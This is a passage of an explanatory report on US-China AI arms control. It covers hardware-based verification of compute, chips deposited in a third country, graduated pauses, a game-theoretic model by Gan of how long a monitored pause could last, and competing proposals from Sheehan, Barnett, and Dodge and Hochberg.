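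*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains how such tools work. Both sides first read the test code. The code then runs on one side's private data in a protected part of the chip, and only the agreed result comes out. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated the method with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The method also protects testers' questions. A test for knowledge of biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass.

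Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand an attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, he proposes that chips record a digital fingerprint of each computation. Inspectors would later work in a data centre guarded by both countries, where they would use the fingerprints to confirm that they had received the true data and run their checks. He expects a robust system to take a few years of research and policymaking.

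### Compute in a third country

Inspection reveals a broken promise but does not punish it. A reducible cost could punish it, and Patell and Guest suggest that the United States deposit valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it threatened another state's survival.

They see three difficulties. If the host returned the deposit after a fixed time, an aggressive government could wait to get it back and then attack. The deposit would also have to be large enough to deter without being too large for American politicians to accept. And a country with an overwhelming military lead might simply take it back.

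Chips solve part of the first problem. The United States could house many of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely indefinitely, so the host would not need to return them. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. The threat of destruction also makes theft harder, because an attacker would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time.

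A deposit of chips loses value quickly. If the United States placed a fifth of its compute abroad, and its total compute doubled every six months, those chips would make up little more than 1% of the total two years later. Washington would have to keep adding to the deposit. Patell and Guest mention historical artefacts as a possible deposit, which would not become more plentiful in a richer world. The host country would need Beijing's trust and enough independence to defy Washington, and no country has volunteered.

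Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make a promise impossible to break. The United States could build AI that cannot design devastating weapons, or that refuses to even when the US government asks. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Beijing would also need proof that no secret model lacked the guarantee, and that a guaranteed model would not help build a successor without it. Ordinary scientific work could still produce something an army could use. Locking in a model's behaviour would also make a developer's mistakes harder to correct.

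A more modest version would bind a data centre for a limited period. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that owners could use secure hardware to enforce a rule on their own chips, such as one that blocks moving a powerful model's weights to unapproved devices. Unlike the company pauses of 2026, the rule would stay in force until it expired, even if the owner changed its mind. The owner could still train on other chips, so a rival would need separate evidence that no large training run was happening elsewhere.

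### Small steps, announced in advance

A government may be afraid to begin with inspections or deposits. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side announce a small conciliatory move, invite its rival to respond, and carry out the move on schedule. If the rival matched it, the first side would make a slightly larger one. If the rival took advantage of it, the first side would stop, having lost little.

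In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months Washington and Moscow had signed a treaty banning such tests, helped by years of earlier negotiation. Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States went on testing, and after about 18 months the Soviet Union resumed testing too.

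In the earlier example, a restrainer lost 4 points by pausing for six months. If it paused for one month first and stopped when China did not respond, it would lose only two-thirds of a point. But China would learn less from that first month, because a racer would lose just 2 points by copying it and would keep its lead once China matched its pauses. Graduated steps are therefore a slow way to learn what a rival wants, but if they continue, both countries will have slowed down.

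None of the company pauses of 2026 followed this plan. Anthropic could come closer by offering to extend its 14-day wait to 28 days if a leading Chinese developer adopted the same rule. Each company would need outside evaluators to confirm the wait, since nobody abroad can see how a company uses a model internally. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the question of which unilateral moves could reduce racing as still open.

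### How long a pause could hold

Inspectors mostly discover a breach after it has begun, so inspections help only if the other country still has time to respond. Gan's main argument, published in November 2026, is that the time to respond shrinks during a pause.

In the model described earlier, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Here both countries stop making their AI more capable for 36 months but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but each country's compute keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly restarts after a year, it has four times as much compute and needs only 8.6 months to catch up. If it restarts after two years, it needs 5.7 months.

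Gan then assigns invented values to the outcomes:

- Each country gets 2.5 if both pause.
- Each gets 1 if both race.
- A country that advances in secret and meets no response gets 3.2, while the one left waiting gets 0.6.

If inspectors catch the breach in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race, so the cheating country's payoff is 1. Successful cheating would raise a country's payoff by 0.7, and being caught in time would cut that higher payoff by 2.2. A country therefore has no incentive to cheat if inspectors have at least a 32% chance of catching it in time. The less time they have, the more closely they must inspect to reach 32%, and the more both countries must spend on monitoring.

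| Months into the pause | Months left to respond | Cost of monitoring to each country | What each country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A country has no reason to stay in the agreement once it keeps less than the 1 point it would get from racing. This happens in month 18.9, when the response time falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. A leader that needed two months to restart its own research would have to end the agreement in month 10.9. Verified safety research of equal scale on both sides would make pausing more valuable and extend the agreement to month 25.5.

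A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up sooner. If it were still six months behind, it would take 4.4 months, and an agreement could begin only if monitoring were much cheaper. Gan's main example, in which the follower is short of compute, fits China better today, but it would no longer fit if Huawei's chips caught up.

Fear of AI can weaken an agreement as well as motivate one. Gan also tried a version in which a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower overtake it than rejoin the race, and a follower that knew this could cheat safely. Six months of safety research would make a race less deadly, and so make the leader's threat to restart it believable. In this version, the agreement therefore works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

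Gan chose these values for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. He leaves out false alarms and the loss of secrets, which would probably shorten an agreement, and repeated dealings between the countries, which might lengthen it. His reasoning is more reliable than the dates, but it depends on compute growing during the pause. If both governments also stopped adding chips, the response time would not shrink. Given what American companies are spending on data centres, copying that promise would be very expensive for a government that intended to race.

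### Whether to seek an agreement at all

Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He proposes that each country make its own systems safer in parallel, while officials exchange warnings and testing methods. He argues that without any information, leaders will assume their rival has abandoned safety to win the race. Talks could correct this even if neither side trusted the other's intentions. He thinks American officials should walk away if Beijing offers safety measures only in return for looser chip controls. His plan could start immediately, but it limits neither country, and he concedes it may not be enough.

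MacCarthy and Schonander want a similar but more official exchange, with regular meetings of government experts on a short list of dangers. The list includes cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. Export controls, open models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. They would consider red lines and limits on releases only after the meetings had restored some trust. Bessent's November description of the dialogue comes close to this. But a government racing to develop AI gives up little by attending such meetings, so they may never build the trust that is supposed to come first.

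In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should prepare now to limit compute, even if they don't yet want limits. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Under his plan, states would ban training runs above an agreed size, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade.

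Barnett considers the matter urgent because governments could not reverse some developments. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards, and nobody could prove to a rival that every copy was gone. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates he cites. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 10²⁵ at the slow end and less than 10²³ at the fast end. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit on training compute and inspecting smaller sites.

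A government intent on racing could accept Barnett's plan only by giving up the race or cheating on a large scale, so accepting it would be a far stronger signal of restraint than joining a dialogue. The plan would also require each government to reassure its rival about military data centres and classified research, which may be more than either could accept.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject any such deal. They argue that China wants limits because it is behind and intends to cheat. They expect that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations in the Cold War. They want the United States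 to deny China chips and chipmaking tools and develop AI as quickly as possible.

Whistleblowers and staff interviews need no new technology, but a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret training run would risk prosecution for spying. An American engineer could turn to lawyers, journalists and members of Congress. Beijing would therefore learn more than Washington from the checks that are ready today.

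Dodge and Hochberg go too far when they say that nobody can inspect or cap computing time. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this claim and that they then edited it. Inspectors can count chips, and they could enforce a limit on the size of training runs without judging what each model was for. If both countries kept to a pause, it wouldn't favour the one that is behind, because the gap would stay the same. Whether the United States would lose by such a deal depends mainly on whether inspectors would catch a secret Chinese programme in time. Engineers can test part of that question now, as Lucid's testers do when they try to fool the monitors on their own chips.
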